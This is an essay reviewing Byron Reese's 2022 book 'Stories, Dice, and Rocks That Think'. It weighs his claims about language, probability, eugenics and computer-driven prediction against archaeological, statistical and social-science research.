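# Byron Reese's Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think (2022): Language, Probability, Computers and the Case for AI as a Tool

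## What does the book argue, and who wrote it?

*Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* is a popular history of human thought by Byron Reese, an American technology entrepreneur who also writes and lectures as a futurist. BenBella Books published it in August 2022. Reese argues that people came to master the planet because they learned, in three steps, to look ahead. Language let them imagine the future, probability theory let them calculate it, and computers now do the calculating for them.

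Reese came to this subject from business, not from archaeology or mathematics. In *Byron Reese on Stories, Dice and Rocks That Think*, an interview from the month before publication, Danaylov (2022) credits him with two NASDAQ listings and the sale of three companies he had founded. At the time, Reese ran JJ Kent, a company that used AI to devise new consumer products. He had earlier been chief executive of Gigaom, a technology research firm, and he created and hosted *Voices in AI*, a podcast of conversations with people in the field. His previous book, *The Fourth Age* (2018), dealt with robots and conscious computers, and *We Are Agora* followed in December 2023. Danaylov calls him a "techno-optimist but AI-skeptic", which fits, since Reese expects great things of computers but does not believe that a machine with general intelligence is possible.

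The book began with a visit to the eye doctor, as Reese told Adam Gamwell in a podcast interview, This Anthro Life's *How Humans Learned to See the Future with Byron Reese* (2022). The doctor had always wondered which species was coming up behind humans as the second highly intelligent one on Earth. Reese thought this a great question, then realised that there was no candidate, not even a distant one. He said that beavers build the dam they have always built and have not moved on to cement, and that dolphins, if they are really so smart, might have managed a postal system by now. The book's introduction makes the same point with a joke about the missing Bronze Age beavers and Iron Age iguanas.

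The joke changes the doctor's question slightly. Many animals are clever, but Reese wants to explain why only humans have technology that keeps improving, enough to take people from the first aeroplane to the moon in three generations.

### The three acts

The "stories" in the title are mostly the scenarios that people run in their heads all day, rather than tales. A driver stuck in traffic, for example, pictures cutting in front of the next car to reach an exit, pictures staying put, and compares the two. To do this, the driver draws on memories of particular past events. Reese uses the term "mental time travel" for recalling such events and picturing possible future ones. He thinks other animals largely lack this ability, so a dog can know what "sit" means without remembering that it sat last Tuesday and got a reward. In a short summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, also titled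 *Stories, Dice, And Rocks That Think*, Reese attributes the ability to a small change in the brain that gave some humans symbolic language, which they used first for thinking and only later for talking. He calls this "the awakening" and infers it from the archaeological record, where he sees stone tools that hardly change for more than a million years and then a sudden burst of art. His dates for it vary from about 50,000 years ago in the book's introduction to as many as 80,000 in the summary.

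Dice stand for probability. For most of the time since the awakening, people could imagine several futures but had no reliable way to tell which was likelier. "We wanted to systematize forecasting, transforming it from an art to a science," Reese writes in the introduction, which Startupbusiness' *We Are Agora, Byron Reese explores the micro and macro of life* quotes at length. He thinks people were held back as much by their picture of reality as by their arithmetic. They attributed events to destiny, an unbreakable chain of causes, hidden connections between things (hence the priest who studied a chicken's entrails), or the will of whoever was acting, but not to chance. That changed in seventeenth-century France, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out the mathematics of an interrupted game of chance. A single coin toss remains unpredictable, but a thousand tosses together are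 very predictable, and Reese argues that insurance, much of finance and a good deal of the modern world depend on that fact.

The rocks that think are silicon chips. With probability theory, people could calculate the future, but they still had to do the sums. Reese gives the example of a man who spent his life computing some thirty digits of pi, which ended up on his tombstone; a computer now produces a million digits in seconds. In notes to an earlier episode on this act, the host of The Innovation Show's *Are Humans Part of a Superorganism?* gives another reason for building such machines: human minds are better suited to thinking in stories than in logic, so "we taught rocks how to think". In this act, Reese also describes his hope for a digital mirror, a continuously updated copy of the world in computer memory.

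By putting computers in the third act, after language and probability, Reese presents them as one more aid to human foresight. Neither language nor probability has aims of its own, so a reader may well accept this view of computers before meeting any argument for it. Computers also differ in kind from the other two. In Reese's telling, language and probability each let people do something they could not do before, whereas a computer, at least the sort that appears in this outline, does an existing job faster and on a larger scale.

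### Agora

Throughout his history, Reese describes humanity as a single large organism whose knowledge is spread across many people and their records. He calls this organism Agora, after the Greek word for a marketplace.

The book's argument starts with five people who want to kill a mammoth. They agree on a plan, with two of them hiding in the trees, and shout corrections at each other once the attack is under way. Reese told This Anthro Life that the mammoth is then fighting one creature with ten arms, ten legs and five heads, rather than five humans. Wolves cooperate in hunts too, but speech also lets people assign roles before the prey is in sight and reassign them during the fight.

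Speech also changes how knowledge spreads. According to Reese, DNA was the only place to store information for nearly all of the history of life. A monarch butterfly can find its way to Mexico because evolution very slowly put the directions in its genes. Without language, a population learns to avoid a poisonous berry only as the individuals who like it die and the ones who dislike it leave more offspring. In the 2022 interview, Reese guessed that this takes 10,000 years. With language, somebody says "don't eat the green berries" and the whole camp knows within five minutes.

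These numbers are illustrative and shouldn't be relied on. When Reese told the story again in This Anthro Life's *Investigating Superorganisms and The Collective Intelligence of Humans* (2024), the 10,000 years had become 100,000 and the five minutes had become five seconds. A bigger problem with the early version is that it leaves out ordinary learning. A rat that falls ill after trying a new food will avoid that food afterwards, with no change to its genes. Reese corrected this in the 2024 interview, where he named brains as the second place where life stored information, starting about 500 million years ago, and described speech as a protocol for passing data from one brain to another. This makes the claim for language more modest and more believable, because animals could already learn within a lifetime and language gave people an easy way to pass that learning on.

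The last step, writing, moved knowledge entirely out of the body. Reese calls the result a "species-wide genome", and nobody carries all of it. He says most of it is junk, as with DNA, but it also holds the instructions for everything people know how to make. The comparison describes storage well but inheritance less well, because a harmful gene tends to die out with its carriers, while a false sentence can spread to strangers as quickly as a true one and may not harm the people who believe it.

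Reese's favourite evidence for Agora is a pencil. He takes it from "I, Pencil", an essay that Leonard Read published in 1958, whose point is that no single person knows how to make one. Somebody would have to mine the ore and smelt it, fell the tree and mix the paint, and no one alive can do all of that. Yet pencils get made. Reese then moves up to the smartphone. A human body contains thirty or forty chemical elements, he says, and a smartphone contains about sixty, drawn from a supply chain that is almost impossible to take in. No person knows how to make one, "but collectively the superorganism, which I call Agora, does". (In the 2022 interview he goes on to say that a smartphone is a lot harder to make than a human being. Counting elements does not show that. It shows how many mines and refineries the phone depends on, and no factory can yet build a person.)

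The pencil example is strong evidence that a group can hold knowledge that no single member has, but it doesn't settle whether the group is an organism. Read drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. He was astonished that the work gets done without a master mind. In his account, prices and trade bring together people who have never met and who may not care about pencils. Reese accepts the same facts but asks who is making the pencil. He said in 2024 that people talk about Adam Smith's invisible hand without ever saying whose hand it is, and he thinks it is Agora's. But the invisible hand might just be the market, with no organism behind it.

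### Metaphor or animal?

How much this matters depends on how literally Reese means it, and his position on that has changed. In 2022 he told This Anthro Life that listeners were free to treat Agora as a "metaphor" for the way people achieve more when they cooperate. In the same conversation, though, he talked of Agora waking up, growing and maturing, with its stories changing from tales about the night sky to fables about how to deal with strangers. If people pool what they know and pass it on, the three-act argument about prediction holds whether or not Agora is alive.

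In his next book, *We Are Agora*, Reese drops the metaphor and asks whether humans literally belong to a superorganism that is alive and conscious and has goals of its own. He models the idea on the beehive, which he knows from keeping bees. A hive holds its temperature steady though a single bee cannot, outlives its bees by many years, and can reproduce, so Reese counts it as an animal in its own right. To test whether humanity is one too, he listed things that ought to be true if it were. He discussed two of them in the 2024 interview with This Anthro Life: the parts of a superorganism can no longer survive alone, and it forces them to conform. He finds both in modern society, where few people would last long on a desert island and a surgeon who ignores standard practice may end up in jail. He finished the book convinced that humanity is a superorganism, though he grants that nobody can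 be sure.

The tests are weaker than they sound, because one would expect any large economy to have specialists who depend on one another and follow shared rules, whether or not it is a living creature. The comparison with bees is also imperfect, because worker bees mostly leave reproduction to the queen, which ties their evolutionary fate to the hive's, and humans have no such arrangement.

For the earlier book, it is safest to read Reese's organism as a metaphor. In 2024, after describing a future full of sensors and pooled data, Reese added that none of this equipment is part of Agora, which consists of people whose abilities the technology amplifies. So even in the literal form of the theory, computers are tools the organism uses and not part of it.

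### What kind of book it is, and how readers took it

Penguin Random House files *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* under science and technology and under world history, which is about right. It is a popular synthesis, with jokes, footnotes and pop-culture references. Reese works through twenty purposes that stories serve, and in the epilogue he adds a twenty-first, that stories give a life its meaning. The book is not a work on AI safety. When the 2022 interview turned to dangers, Reese talked about what people might do with the technology, such as a government using total records to find a dissident in three minutes, and about eugenics as an earlier case of cruelty backed by the authority of data. He did not discuss systems that pursue aims against their users. Readers have to infer what the book implies about that risk from its account of what computers are.

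Reviews are few and mostly kind. The fullest is Irish Tech News' *Stories, Dice & Rocks That Think, reviewed*, which is also the most useful because it includes a complaint. The reviewer felt that roughly the first 150 pages, half the book, read at times like "interesting after dinner anecdotes" that did not form an argument. The reviewer found the theme better developed after that, and ended by calling the book insightful and well worth reading. The distributor, Simon & Schuster, quotes the praise on its page for *Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* but leaves out the complaint. A short notice on the Italian site Startupbusiness calls the book clear and pleasant. The notice's author seems also to have written the preface to the Italian edition of *The Fourth Age*.

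*Stories, Dice, and Rocks That Think* has 61 ratings on Goodreads, 53 of them four or five stars. That is a small sample, and three of the nine written reviews come from people who received free advance copies. The two critical reviews both say that the probability section drags. One adds that the part on computers is too brief and that the book reads like three distinct sections "clumsily linked together". Irish Tech News placed the slow stretch earlier, but also found the material good and loosely joined. None of these reviewers checks the archaeology or the mathematics.

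## Do language and probability explain human power as the book says?

Reese's case for language starts with the Acheulean hand axe, a large, teardrop-shaped tool of flaked stone. In his summary of the book, Reese writes that *Homo erectus*, probably an ancestor of modern humans, knew how to make this one tool and went 86,000 generations without improving it. If every maker had copied a parent's axe, he reasons, small mistakes would have added up, and axes from Asia would look different from axes from Africa. They look nearly identical to him, so he concludes that the axe was a "genetic object", like a bird's nest, and that its makers probably didn't know what they were doing.

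Corbey, Jagich and colleagues (2016), in *The acheulean handaxe*, made a more careful version of this argument. In experiments, people's copies of an object typically miss the target by 3 to 5 per cent, and the error compounds as each copy becomes the model for the next. Yet a large sample of hand axes varied less in size than it should have if such errors had accumulated. From this and other evidence they infer that genes may have controlled the axe's form "at least partly". But they also report that hand axes generally became smaller, thinner and more finely made over time, and that the same toolkit included cleavers, picks and flake tools.

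Most archaeologists still think that hand axe makers learned from one another. McNabb, in *Further Thoughts on Genetic Arguments for Handaxes*, objects that the copying-error figure comes from people resizing pictures of axes on iPads, which is a poor substitute for striking flakes off a rock. He also thinks the axes' similarity has more ordinary causes. Table knives have kept a blade and a handle for centuries because the design works, and only a limited number of shapes give a butcher a usable edge. When he compared axes of different ages, he found that those from three sites around Casablanca became thinner, wider and less pointed over time, while those from three layers of the Cave of Hearths in South Africa showed no significant change.

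In his reply, *Baldwin effects in early stone tools*, Corbey concedes the point about copying errors, since practical constraints would have hidden them, but he still sees a role for genes. If a skill remains useful for thousands of generations, selection can favour individuals who need less and less teaching to acquire it, which biologists call the Baldwin effect. He adds that even beavers learn and make decisions as they build, so Reese's favourite comparison doesn't show that *Homo erectus* worked mindlessly.

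A third possibility is that each maker could work out the shape alone. In *Stone tool shaping without direct cultural transmission* (2026), Ferar, Moos and colleagues had two novices tell an expert which flakes to remove, one at a time, to match a hand axe that the expert couldn't see. Three specialists judged the results. All three accepted one piece as a hand axe, though they rated its likeness to the target at only 2.7 out of 9 on average. The novices were modern adults with a lifetime of other learning, so the experiment doesn't show what *Homo erectus* could do, but it weakens the inference from a stable shape to either genes or copying.

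The bigger problem for Reese's timeline is that technology was improving several hundred thousand years before the awakening he credits with starting it. Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault conclude that people began to accumulate technical knowledge rapidly about 600,000 years ago (ASU News, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). *What Is the Acheulean?* (Moncel, Cucart-Mora and colleagues, 2026) describes growing innovation and sharper regional differences after about 500,000 years ago.

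### Cave art and the awakening

Reese's second piece of evidence is the painted cave at Chauvet in France, which he dates to 30,000 BCE. The record shows "nothing, nothing, nothing", he writes in the summary, and then Chauvet, with carved figures and musical instruments from the same time. He told This Anthro Life that painters in France 40,000 years ago found charcoal not black enough and fetched a mineral called hausmannite from 140 miles away. (That story seems to belong to Lascaux, whose paintings are more than ten thousand years younger than Chauvet's.)

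Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had argued against this kind of story in *The revolution that wasn't* (2000). They found that the supposed signs of a sudden revolution, such as blades, bone tools, fishing, long-distance exchange and pigment use, appeared in Africa tens of thousands of years earlier than in Europe. The signs emerged at different places and times, some more than 200,000 years ago. On this view, the change in Europe looks sudden because modern humans arrived there late and brought old habits with them.

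Newer dates show that Chauvet's art was not the earliest. *Narrative cave art in Indonesia by 51,200 years ago* (2024) describes a painting on Sulawesi of human-like figures with a pig, the earliest known picture of recognisable things. A hand stencil from Sulawesi is even older, at least 67,800 years according to Nature Asia's *Archaeology* (2026). Arab News' *Archeologists discover world’s oldest artwork in Indonesia’s Sulawesi* dates it to about 1,100 years before stencils in Spain that some researchers attribute to Neanderthals. If that disputed attribution is right, another kind of human also made art.

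The stencil falls within the 50,000 to 70,000 years ago that Reese gives for the change in the brain, so the new dates don't refute an awakening. The mutation is harder to defend. Reese imagined in the interview that one person acquired it, with nobody to talk to, and that three generations later a whole band of 120 had it. But a parent with one copy of a new mutation passes it to half the children on average, so even if every carrier raised six children, the third generation would have only about 27 carriers. The mutation would also have had to reach people who already lived far apart. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues, in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population 135 thousand years ago* (2025), date the first split among the ancestors of living peoples to about 135,000 years ago. All living peoples have language, so the capacity for it probably existed before the split.

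### Is language for thinking?

Reese claims that language served thinking before talking, and he supports this by quoting Helen Keller, who wrote that she hadn't known she was a separate being before her teacher came. Keller wrote this as an adult, after she had learned language, and she had heard speech as a child until an illness at nineteen months. Her account is moving, but we can't tell from it which effects came from language and which came from company and teaching.

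*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) presents better evidence, and it goes against Reese. Some people with aphasia have lost most of their vocabulary and grammar to brain damage, yet can still do arithmetic, reason about causes, plan, and work out what somebody else believes. In brain scans of healthy people, a network of areas, mostly on the left side, responds when they understand or produce sentences but not when they do sums or solve logical problems, which engage other areas. Languages also have features that help listeners understand a message despite noise or lapses in attention. Fedorenko told MIT News (2024) that such features would be irrelevant if language were mainly for private thought.

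These patients had language before they lost it, and Fedorenko and colleagues leave open whether language helps children develop some abilities. They also decline to make strong claims about how language evolved, which is the subject of Reese's story. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that language can enhance thought without being necessary for it, as when people think about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, goes further, arguing that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, but he relies on aesthetics and linguistic theory rather than evidence from patients.

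Reese could give up this claim without weakening his argument much. His best examples, the mammoth hunt and the poisonous berries, are about people telling each other things. If language mainly made knowledge easy to pass on, it could still account for a great deal of human power.

### Do animals plan?

Reese needs more evidence about animals, because he thinks they lack the ability to picture a future. In the interview, he allowed that a few species could "maybe" think a few hours ahead, but not as far ahead as planning for a pension requires.

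Caroline Raby and colleagues tested this in *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays* (2007). Eight jays spent alternate mornings in two compartments and found breakfast in only one. Their food came as powder, so they couldn't store it. One evening the experimenters gave them whole pine nuts and access to both compartments. The jays hid about three times as many nuts in the compartment where they had gone hungry. In *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath taught five ravens to open a box with a stone tool. The researchers took the box away, later offered the ravens a choice of objects, and brought the box back after a further delay. The ravens picked the right tool in about four out of five trials and still did well when the delay was 17 hours.

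Sceptics think the birds may not have imagined the future at all. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis suggested that jays might tend to store food in places they associate with hunger. The ravens had already been rewarded many times for using the tool, so they could have come to value it for itself. Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a computer model of ordinary associative learning could reproduce results of this kind. The experiments make it hard to maintain that animals live entirely in the present, though they don't prove that a raven imagines tomorrow. A difference in how far ahead people and animals can think is easier to defend. People routinely use language to plan next year's harvest together, which no jay has done.

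### An interrupted game

Pascal and Fermat solved a gambling puzzle called the problem of points. In Reese's telling, Harry gets a point for each head and Tom for each tail, and the first to three takes the pot. The puzzle is how they should divide the money if they lose the coin when Harry leads 2 to 1.

At most two more tosses would have settled the game, and they could have come out as head-head, head-tail, tail-head or tail-tail. These four outcomes are equally likely and Tom wins only with tail-tail, so Harry should get three-quarters of the pot. His share is the same if play stops as soon as a head comes up, because he wins on the first toss half the time and on the second a quarter of the time.

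Reese dates the solution to 1652 in the interview, but Pascal and Fermat exchanged their letters about it in 1654. Pascal worked through this score, with each player staking 32 gold coins. If the leader loses the next round, the score is level and he is owed his 32 back. If he wins, he takes all 64. He is therefore sure of 32 and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so he should get 48. Pascal's method works backwards from the end of the game, while Fermat's counts the possible endings. If the leader needs *a* points and the opponent needs *b*, Fermat's method imagines *a* + *b* − 1 more tosses, with heads giving the leader a point, and counts the sequences with at least *a* heads.

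Earlier writers had divided the pot by points already won, which would give Harry two-thirds. Reese tries to show what is wrong with such rules by imagining a game to a million with the score at 900,999 to 900,998. The example fails because the players are almost level and should split the pot almost evenly. He may have meant 999,999 to 999,998. Then Harry needs one point and Tom two, so Harry should again get three-quarters, but the old rule gives him barely more than half because it doesn't account for how the game could still go.

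### Order in a thousand tosses

Reese's claim about 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is easy to check. The average number of heads is 500, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about 15.8. About 95 runs in 100 will give between 469 and 531 heads. A result below 400 or above 600 is more than six standard deviations from the average and has a chance of about 1 in 5.5 billion. Reese said 1 in 16 billion in the interview. In his summary he gives the safer "one in many billions", but adds that it won't happen however many times one tries. That is wrong, because one would expect it about once in 5.5 billion runs.

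With more tosses, the count of heads tends to stray further from half, but the deviation shrinks as a share of the tosses. The standard deviation is about 16 heads for a thousand tosses, or 1.6 per cent, and 500 heads for a million, or 0.05 per cent. For the same reason, an insurer with many customers can know roughly what it will pay out without knowing who will claim.

All this depends on the tosses being independent. If somebody glued a thousand coins together, heads up, and tossed the whole sheet, it would land all heads or all tails, so having many coins wouldn't make the result more predictable. Reese's example of workplace electrocutions in the United States, 166 one year and 160 the next, works because one worker's accident rarely causes another's. For independent accidents at that rate, the yearly count would typically vary by about 13 around its average, so a change of 6 is unremarkable.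 Mortgage defaults in a housing crash are more like the glued coins. Every electrocution has causes, which differ from case to case, so steady totals don't show, as Reese suggests they do, that the events are random "at core".

Reese is more certain than the evidence allows about how much of the modern world came from this mathematics. He says the insurance industry arose once people had it, but merchants in Genoa were signing marine insurance contracts in the fourteenth century. He also says governments sold annuities, a yearly income for life, at one price to young and old because people thought the risk of death was the same at every age. But a table attributed to the Roman jurist Ulpian had already valued such incomes by age. In 1693, the year Edmond Halley published his calculations of annuity prices from records of deaths, the English government was still offering buyers of all ages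 the same 14 per cent. Pricing annuities by age required records as well as mathematics, and governments didn't necessarily use them once they were available. Probability made insurance and public finance much more reliable, but it didn't create them.

### Galton and the wrong argument against eugenics

The book's probability section includes a chapter on eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children. The chapter centres on Francis Galton (Reese calls him Thomas in the interview), the Victorian scientist who coined the word "eugenics" and discovered regression to the mean. In 1886 Galton published the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. Tall parents' children were also tall on average, but only about two-thirds as far above the population average as their parents.

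Reese explains regression to the mean with a ball falling through rows of pins, a device Galton invented. A very tall person is like a ball that happened to bounce the same way ten times, and their child's ball starts again near the top. Reese concludes that eugenics can't work, because a smart person has a fairly smart child, whose own child is "just normal". He says his fifteen-year-old son asked how Galton could have failed to see this.

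Galton was wrong about a great deal, but he hadn't missed that. Animal and plant breeders use a formula called the breeder's equation: response = heritability × selection differential. The selection differential is how far the chosen parents' average is from the population's. Heritability is the share of the variation that comes from genes parents reliably pass on, and the response is how far the next generation's average moves. If the parents average 3 inches above the mean and heritability is two-thirds, their children will average 2 inches above it, so the average rises even though the children regress by an inch.

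It needn't fall back afterwards either. The lost inch came from the parents' luck, in nutrition for example, which children don't inherit. In this simple model the remaining 2 inches are genetic, so if the children of tall parents later have children with one another, the grandchildren will also average 2 inches above the old mean. Reese's slide back to normal happens when descendants of tall people keep marrying people of average height. Breeders prevent that. In an Illinois experiment that began in 1896, researchers kept replanting the maize with the oiliest kernels, and over about a hundred generations the oil content rose from about 5 per cent to more than 20.

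In 1917 the geneticist Reginald Punnett made a good statistical objection to the eugenics of the time. If a condition appears only in people with two copies of a gene and affects 1 person in 100, most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers, who would not be sterilised. Even if no affected person had children, it would take about 90 generations to reduce the rate to 1 in 10,000. But this shows only that sterilisation would work slowly against one kind of trait, and the objection wouldn't apply to a programme that could identify carriers.

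In *Buck v. Bell* (1927) the US Supreme Court let Virginia sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman whom the state had labelled feeble-minded, like her mother. The vote was 8 to 1, as Reese says, and Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough". The third generation was Buck's infant daughter, who later made her school's honour roll. States went on to sterilise tens of thousands of people, in Oregon as late as 1981. The diagnosis was bad and so was much of the genetics, but Virginia would have wronged Buck even if both had been sound, because it cut into her body and ended her chance of having more children, without her consent and for the supposed good of other people.

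## How does the book make computers an extension of human thinking?

In the third act of Reese's book, people have the mathematics of probability but still lack enough records and the capacity to use them. In the chapter that Big Think republished, Reese lists five human shortcomings: people are bad at mathematics, reason poorly, collect data poorly, can handle only a little of it, and can't grasp how complex their world is. He argues that computers with sensors can remedy each one, because they are "perfect at math", can reason flawlessly, can collect and analyse unlimited data, and, with enough processing power, can work out how everything is connected.

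The first four shortcomings are mostly about accuracy, speed and volume, and computers clearly help with these, although flawless reasoning from a false premise can still lead to a false conclusion. The fifth is about understanding. In the 2022 interview with This Anthro Life, Reese said that people now have forecasting machines they no longer understand. Someone who follows their forecasts may act more wisely without understanding the world's complexity any better.

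### From clean data to a digital mirror

Reese thinks that data, not computers, holds AI back. He means systems that learn from examples people have labelled, such as emails marked as spam or not spam. He writes that cleaning and labelling data is so slow that even if all innovation in AI stopped, applying what already exists would take decades. Sensors remove this bottleneck because they let a machine gather its own data. With enough sensors, a computer can maintain a digital mirror, or live copy, of some part of the world.

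Reese's example is traffic. Phones send their locations to a computer, which calculates how fast each one is moving from successive readings. If a hundred phones on an interstate are moving at three miles an hour while the access road beside it is clear, the computer infers a collision and estimates the journey time by each route. Drivers then get a new route and arrival time. The system diverts only some of them, "just enough to balance things out".

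In an invented example, 1,000 drivers are heading for the same town. The blocked interstate takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 25 cars on it, and the access road takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 50. The trip takes 50 minutes if everybody uses the interstate and 30 if everybody uses the access road. If 667 use the access road, both routes take about 23 minutes and nobody would gain by switching. No driver could work that out from behind the wheel, but a computer can, so traffic is a good example of a computer extending what people can think about.

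Reese calls sensor data "unambiguous and clean", which is too generous. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert slowly pulled a handcart holding 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam on a nearly empty street. The phones had reported their positions correctly, but they weren't in cars. Sensors can also consistently err in one direction, and more readings from the same device would repeat the error. Michael Sjoding and colleagues found in 2020 that pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger to measure oxygen in the blood, missed dangerously low levels nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones.

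Reese extends the idea from traffic to everything else, imagining sensors that log every word people say, every heartbeat, the nutrients in every bite, the goods they pick up in a shop but don't buy, and how hard they clap at a concert. In his summary of the book, he describes keeping such records worldwide for a hundred years so that everyone could learn from what everyone else had tried. He says fifty billion smart devices are already online, but that looks like an old Cisco forecast for 2020. The research firm IoT Analytics counted about 14 billion in 2022, excluding phones and computers.

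Reese calls the result a "species-level brain and memory". It would learn each person's values from their actions and give them advice based on those values, which they could ignore. In the interview he compared it to a metal detector on a beach, whose owner may dig anywhere but would be silly not to dig where it beeps. The book's argument is about memory as much as calculation. Reese notes that Plato's writing survived but his aunt's bunion cure did not. He thinks the system is inevitable and would be a good thing.

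### Would the mirror have found iodine?

Reese's main evidence for logging everything is the great damage that iodine deficiency, niacin deficiency, hookworm and lead did before anybody understood them. A digital mirror, he writes, "would have easily uncovered all of this". American producers began adding iodine to salt in 1924 to prevent goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland. According to the book, the national average IQ then rose by 3.5 points, and by 15 in badly deficient states. In the interview he put the national gain at about five points.

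Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, reached estimates of this size indirectly. Army doctors had recorded goitre among men drafted for the First World War, which showed where the soil and water were short of iodine. The economists had no test scores for individual recruits in the Second World War, but they knew that the army was more likely to send high scorers to the Air Forces. They used those postings to compare men born before and after iodised salt arrived, in places poor and rich in iodine. They estimated a gain of about one standard deviation, or 15 IQ points, for the quarter of the population most short of iodine, and a little under 4 points averaged over everybody.

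Feyrer and colleagues needed both comparisons to separate cause from correlation. Places short of iodine might also have been poorer or had worse schools, and men born later benefited from everything else that improved in the 1920s. So the researchers took the change between older and younger men in iodine-poor places and subtracted the same change in iodine-rich places. The remainder is the effect of iodine, unless something else improved the iodine-poor places at the same time.

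A digital mirror would have made this work easier and might have revealed the pattern decades sooner. But the strongest evidence exists only because people added iodine to salt, which they did because doctors already knew that it prevented goitre. The change also did harm, as thyroid-related deaths rose sharply afterwards, mostly among older people in iodine-deficient places. A computer could count those deaths, but people would still have to decide how to weigh them against the gains to children.

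A system that looks for links between everything will also find many that aren't real. Suppose it tests 10,000 harmless habits for a link to some illness, and flags any link so strong that chance alone would produce it at most 5 per cent of the time. It will raise about 500 false alarms. If another 100 habits really are harmful and the test catches 80 of them, 500 of the 580 alarms, or 86 per cent, are false. Statisticians can deal with this by using a stricter threshold. Dividing the 5 per cent by 10,000 cuts the expected number of false alarms to 0.05, and with data on billions of people the system could still detect quite small effects.

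A stricter threshold does not rule out hidden common causes. People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because many of them smoke, and more data would only make the link between lighters and cancer look more certain. Lead's effect on crime has been hard to settle for this kind of reason. Reese writes that lead from cars "is believed to have caused" the rise in urban crime in the 1960s and 1970s, but Anthony Higney and colleagues pooled the research in 2022 and estimated that falling lead pollution explained only 7 to 28 per cent of the later drop in American homicides.

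One of Reese's own examples shows that people also need experiments. Some smokers taking the antidepressant Wellbutrin noticed that they craved cigarettes less. To find out whether the drug was responsible, Richard Hurt and colleagues randomly assigned 615 smokers to take it or a placebo. They reported in 1997 that after seven weeks 44 per cent of those on the highest dose had stopped smoking, against 19 per cent on the placebo. A digital mirror could supply thousands of clues like the one these smokers noticed, but people would still have to run experiments to find out which were right.

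### How well can data predict a life?

In the interview, Reese complained that people choose a city to live in because an uncle says Tulsa is nice. He thinks a system with a hundred years of everybody's records could give better advice. Such a system would need to predict roughly how a particular person's life would go, which researchers have tried to do with very detailed data.

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest based on a survey that had followed American children from birth. Each team received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected up to about the child's ninth birthday, and six outcomes at age fifteen for half of the families. The teams had to predict those outcomes for the other half, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted.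 Predictions were scored by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The best of the 160 teams scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with four variables did nearly as well. The teams' predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth, so another clever method probably wouldn't have solved the problem.

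Predictions from this survey have remained poor even with more outcomes and more computing. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes and got a median R² of 0.03. Height at fifteen was one of the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at nine did just as well. They used established methods and data on about 2,000 families, so newer methods or larger datasets might do better.

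Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions failed. They separate two kinds of error. One kind would remain even if an algorithm made the best possible use of the information it had, and the other arises because the algorithm was trained on too few cases to do so. A digital mirror should reduce both, since it would record more about each person and cover everybody.

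The Netherlands has a partial version of this in its population registers, which cover work, income, education, housing and family ties for the entire country. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, organised a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The registers cover about 6 million people in that age group, and the best model based on them identified 64 per cent of those who had a child. Of the people it predicted would have a child, only 55 per cent did. Adding records beyond the first 100,000 or so hardly improved the predictions.

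A model based on a survey of 1,382 people did better than the register model, including when Sivak and colleagues compared the two on the same group. Much of its advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have a child, which the registers don't record. A simple model that used only this answer matched or beat 62 per cent of the survey entries. Chance also limits accuracy. In a simulation where everybody's intentions were known and fixed, luck in conception, pregnancy and contraception still kept the best possible score between 0.86 and 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The best actual scores were 0.59 for the registers and 0.76 for the survey.

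Reese could reply that his mirror would hold far more than a register, including every conversation in which a couple talks about having a baby. Those conversations would probably help, but they record what people intend to do, and people change their minds. His point about a thousand coin tosses still holds, since a government can forecast next year's births fairly well without knowing who the parents will be, but the point doesn't extend to advising one person about Tulsa.

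### Where machines see further

Reese told This Anthro Life that people wanted machines that could do this predicting better than they could, and "that's what we have". He's right about weather forecasting. Weather services have built something like a digital mirror. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts combines readings from satellites, balloons, ships and ground stations into an hourly record of the atmosphere going back to 1940, using physical equations to fill the gaps. Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model called GenCast on forty years of this record. They reported in December 2024 that it beat the Centre's leading physics-based system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

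The Centre began using its own learned model daily in February 2025. Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami calculated that in that year's Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model. Weather suits learned models because the same physics applies everywhere and every forecast can soon be checked, so a model has an enormous number of examples to learn from. A person's life provides far fewer examples, because it happens only once and its results come slowly.

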